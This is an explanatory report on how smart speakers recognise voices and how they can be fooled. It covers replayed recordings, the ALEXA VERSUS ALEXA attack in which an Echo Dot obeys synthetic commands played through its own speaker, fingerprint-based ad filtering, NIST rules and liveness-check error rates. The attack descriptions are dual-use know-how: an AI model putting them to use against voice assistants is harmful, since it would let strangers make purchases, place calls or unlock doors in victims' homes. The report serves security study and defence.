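Google treats an unrecognised voice as a guest and withholds personal results such as calendar entries. A guest can still play music and films, by default from the accounts of the first person who set up Voice Match. If nobody has turned on Voice Match, anyone can get personal results, provided the person who set up the device has allowed it.

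Amazon lets the owner use the profile to limit voice orders to recognised voices (*Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*). The owner can also turn off voice purchasing altogether (*Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*). The recognised-voice setting does not cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books, so a stranger or a television could presumably still order an e-book.

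### Recordings, codes and phones

Schönherr and her co-workers write that voice profiles are not meant for security, because "a similar voice or recording can trick the system". GearBrain, a website about connected devices, quotes a warning from Google that "a voice that sounds like yours might be able to access your personal results". Its examples are sending an email, making a payment and viewing a calendar, and it mentions similar voices but not recordings.

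An Amazon customer can also set a four-digit spoken code for purchases, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains. A single random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but an attacker could record the code and replay it. A recognised voice replaced the code when Alexa's voice recognition launched, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Alexa Gains Voice Identification To Recognize Who's Talking*. That was more convenient, but it let an attacker use a recording of the owner's voice without learning the code.

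Approval on a phone is a stronger check because it can't be given by playing audio through a loudspeaker. Gadget Hacks, a how-to site, describes a HomePod setting that makes people authenticate on their iPhone before Siri will give access to notes, reminders and calendar events. The HomePod may also require the phone for locks, though the evidence is thin. In *Using Siri to unlock doors* (2022), a post on Apple's support forum, an owner asks why a HomePod that recognises their voice still requires the iPhone to be unlocked before it will open the basement door. Manuals+'s *Set up multiple users on HomePod*, which reproduces an Apple support page, says voice recognition allows control of secure accessories, but adds that the HomePod might require authentication for some requests. A recognised voice may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to open a lock.

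| Check | What it protects | What an attacker with a loudspeaker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, recognised voices only | Orders, except digital purchases and Amazon Pay | A recording or imitation of an approved person |
| Alexa, spoken code | Purchases | The code |
| Google Voice Match | Personal results | A recording or imitation of the owner |
| HomePod voice recognition | Personal Requests | A recording or imitation of the owner |
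| HomePod, approval on the iPhone | Notes, reminders, calendar events and perhaps locks | Access to the phone |

### Whether any company checks for a loudspeaker

Neither Amazon's page on Voice ID nor Google's on Voice Match mentions liveness or replay detection. Amazon, Google and Apple are not known to have said that their smart speakers run such a check. The speakers may still run one, since a company has good reason not to describe a defence that attackers would want to study.

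The devices' behaviour is better evidence. In the tests described earlier, Echo and Google Home devices carried out commands played through a loudspeaker, so any liveness check they had at the time failed to stop those commands.

### Recognising an advertisement

Amazon tries to identify some sounds that come from loudspeakers, so that its own advertisements don't wake people's devices. Schönherr and her colleagues learned how this works by accessing the software of a first-generation Echo. The method uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a recording that a device can still match after the sound has crossed a room.

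Before it sends any sound to Amazon, the Echo compares what it heard with 50 audio fingerprints stored in its memory. Amazon added about 40 new ones each week, mostly for advertisements then on air. Amazon's servers compare the sound with a larger collection. The Echo reported matches for advertisements that weren't in its local list, so the method makes mistakes.

Amazon can't fingerprint live television in advance, but if a presenter says "Alexa", many Echos wake at the same moment and send the same sound to Amazon's servers. The servers detect the spike and stop the devices from responding.

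Both methods work best against a sound that reaches many homes. Amazon could quickly block a command hidden in a national broadcast, but a sound from one hacked television would match no fingerprint in the collection and cause no spike. A video that people watch at different times might not cause a spike either, though Amazon could add its fingerprint once it knew about the attack.

The servers also run a second, more powerful wake-word detector. If it doesn't find the wake word, they stop the Echo's recording within a second or two. Schönherr and her co-workers found that Google, Apple and Microsoft also check the wake word in the cloud. An adversarial example built to imitate the wake word therefore has to fool two detectors, but a recording of someone saying the wake word should pass both.

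### An Echo that commanded itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *ALEXA VERSUS ALEXA*, made an Echo Dot carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker, although echo cancellation should let a smart speaker ignore most of its own playback. The commands were synthetic speech with no perturbation. They could reach the Echo over Bluetooth from a paired phone or laptop, or through a radio station that the victim had opened with a malicious skill (an app for Alexa). The main tests used Bluetooth.

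On the first-generation Echo that Schönherr and her co-workers examined, the wake-word threshold fell from 0.57 to 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call. The lower threshold helps people wake the Echo over music, but it presumably also makes it easier for the Echo's own playback to wake it, which may have helped the attackers.

The Echo Dot lowered its playback volume when it heard the wake word, which interfered with longer commands. Even with the three best of ten synthetic voices, Esposito and his colleagues could not make it dial a full phone number. They then found a second flaw that kept the volume up. With it, the Echo turned off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9, called a chosen number in 11 of 15 and bought something in 5 of 5, though once it bought the wrong item. With only five purchase attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success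 rate extends down to 57%.

The paper's 99% success rate applies to an Echo with several objects close by, which reflect its sound back to the microphones. In the other positions, the success rate averaged above 50%. In a survey, though, 10 of 18 Echo owners kept their device close to several objects.

The Echo asked for spoken confirmation before calls and purchases, but this did not stop the attackers, whose audio supplied the "yes". The attackers' second skill, which impersonated Alexa, could also have asked the user for a PIN.

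Hidden commands worked much less well than clearly spoken ones. Esposito and his colleagues made adversarial examples with the *Devil's Whisper* method. When another loudspeaker played them close to the Echo, up to 83.5% of the samples woke it. When the Echo played them itself, at most 2% of the samples in any batch produced a complete command, and the best of those worked about 15% of the time when replayed. Echo cancellation may explain much of the gap, because a clear voice can survive partial removal of the sound better than an adversarial perturbation can.

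An attacker would therefore have to use audible commands. In a field study of three households, everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did everyone in the next room unless a closed door was in between, but nobody farther away heard them.

Some commands stopped working after many repeats in a short time. Esposito and his colleagues took this for a defence against replay, which would make it the only sign of one in these tests. Such a defence would be weak, since slightly altered copies still worked, and the originals worked again after a few minutes or once someone moved the device. Echo cancellation could also explain this pattern, since it would have to adapt again after a move.

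To stop such attacks, a device could search the audio it plays for the wake word and ignore any wake-up that coincides with it. It could also use its microphones to check the sound's direction, since the wake word from its own loudspeaker seems to come from several directions at once. Patents describe both ideas, but Esposito and his co-workers could not confirm whether the Echo Dot used either. The first would inconvenience users very little, because it would reject only someone who said the wake word just as the device played it.

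### Amazon's response

Esposito and his co-workers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. In November 2021 the fixes were still pending, and some were planned for December.

In March 2022 Amazon told Threatpost, a security news site, that it had "fixed the remote self-wake issue with Alexa Skills", which it attributed to the long silences that the malicious skill had used to stay open. It added that it monitors skills for malicious behaviour and blocks or deactivates offenders. Amazon didn't mention Bluetooth, the route used in the main tests, so its statement is narrower than Threatpost's report that it had patched the self-issue vulnerability. Amazon may have fixed the Bluetooth route separately.

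The public vulnerability record *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the problem 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. Amazon considered it much less serious, perhaps because the attacker has to come within Bluetooth range or get the victim to open a malicious skill.

### Official guidance on voice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prohibits voice biometrics in its current authentication rules: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". The rules are part of the fourth revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines, published in 2025, which Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* still described as the latest version almost a year later. As Temoshok, Choong and colleagues explain in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the rules cover people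 who use government information systems over a network, so they don't bind the makers of smart speakers.

NIST places its ban on voice as a biometric among its rules on presentation attacks, in which someone presents a fake to a sensor, such as a photograph or a recording. This suggests that spoofing is at least part of the reason for the ban. Face recognition must include a check for such attacks, while for fingerprints and irises the check is only recommended. The biometrics that NIST allows must wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the victim, and this limit applies to every demographic group. Because the limit doesn't cover recordings, a voice system could meet it and still accept one.

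NIST also allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone. A HomePod that requires an unlocked iPhone before it opens a door comes close to meeting this rule, while an Echo that acts on a recognised voice alone does not.

Some of NIST's other rules would not suit smart speakers. NIST recommends a false rejection rate below 5%, which is tolerable for someone who logs in once a day but would allow almost one refusal a day for someone who gives 20 commands. It also allows at most five failed attempts in a row before a delay, or ten if the system checks for presentation attacks. A television could use up those attempts and lock the owner out.

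### What a 2% error rate does

If a liveness check has a false rejection rate of 2% and a household gives 20 commands a day, the check refuses an average of $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$ live commands a day, or one every two and a half days.

Most of the alarms would also be false. If $q$ is the share of commands that are attacks, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, the share of alarms that are real is

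$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + (1-q)\,r}$$

If one command in 10,000 is an attack, and the check misses 2% of attacks and refuses 2% of genuine commands, then out of a million commands it would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and refuse 19,998 genuine commands. About one alarm in 200 would be real. This household gives 10,000 commands in about 500 days, and in that time it would have about 200 false alarms and one attack. Nobody has measured how common such attacks are, but one in 10,000 is probably too high for most homes, which would make the share of real alarms even smaller.

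Even with a better detector, most alarms would be false. VoiceGesture had an equal error rate of about 1% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, the household would have a command refused every five days, and about one alarm in 100 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly one-fortieth of ArrayID's rate on its designers' own recordings. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 live commands with no refusals, roughly three times as many as ArrayID's designers recorded.

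Checking fewer commands would help more. Suppose the household gives one risky command a day, such as a purchase or a request to unlock a door, and attackers attempt only risky commands. If the device checks only those, the same number of attacks falls among 500 commands instead of 10,000. With 2% error rates, the check would refuse a genuine command about once every 50 days, and about one alarm in 11 would be real. If an alarm led to a request for approval on the owner's phone instead of a refusal, a false alarm would delay the owner by a few seconds.
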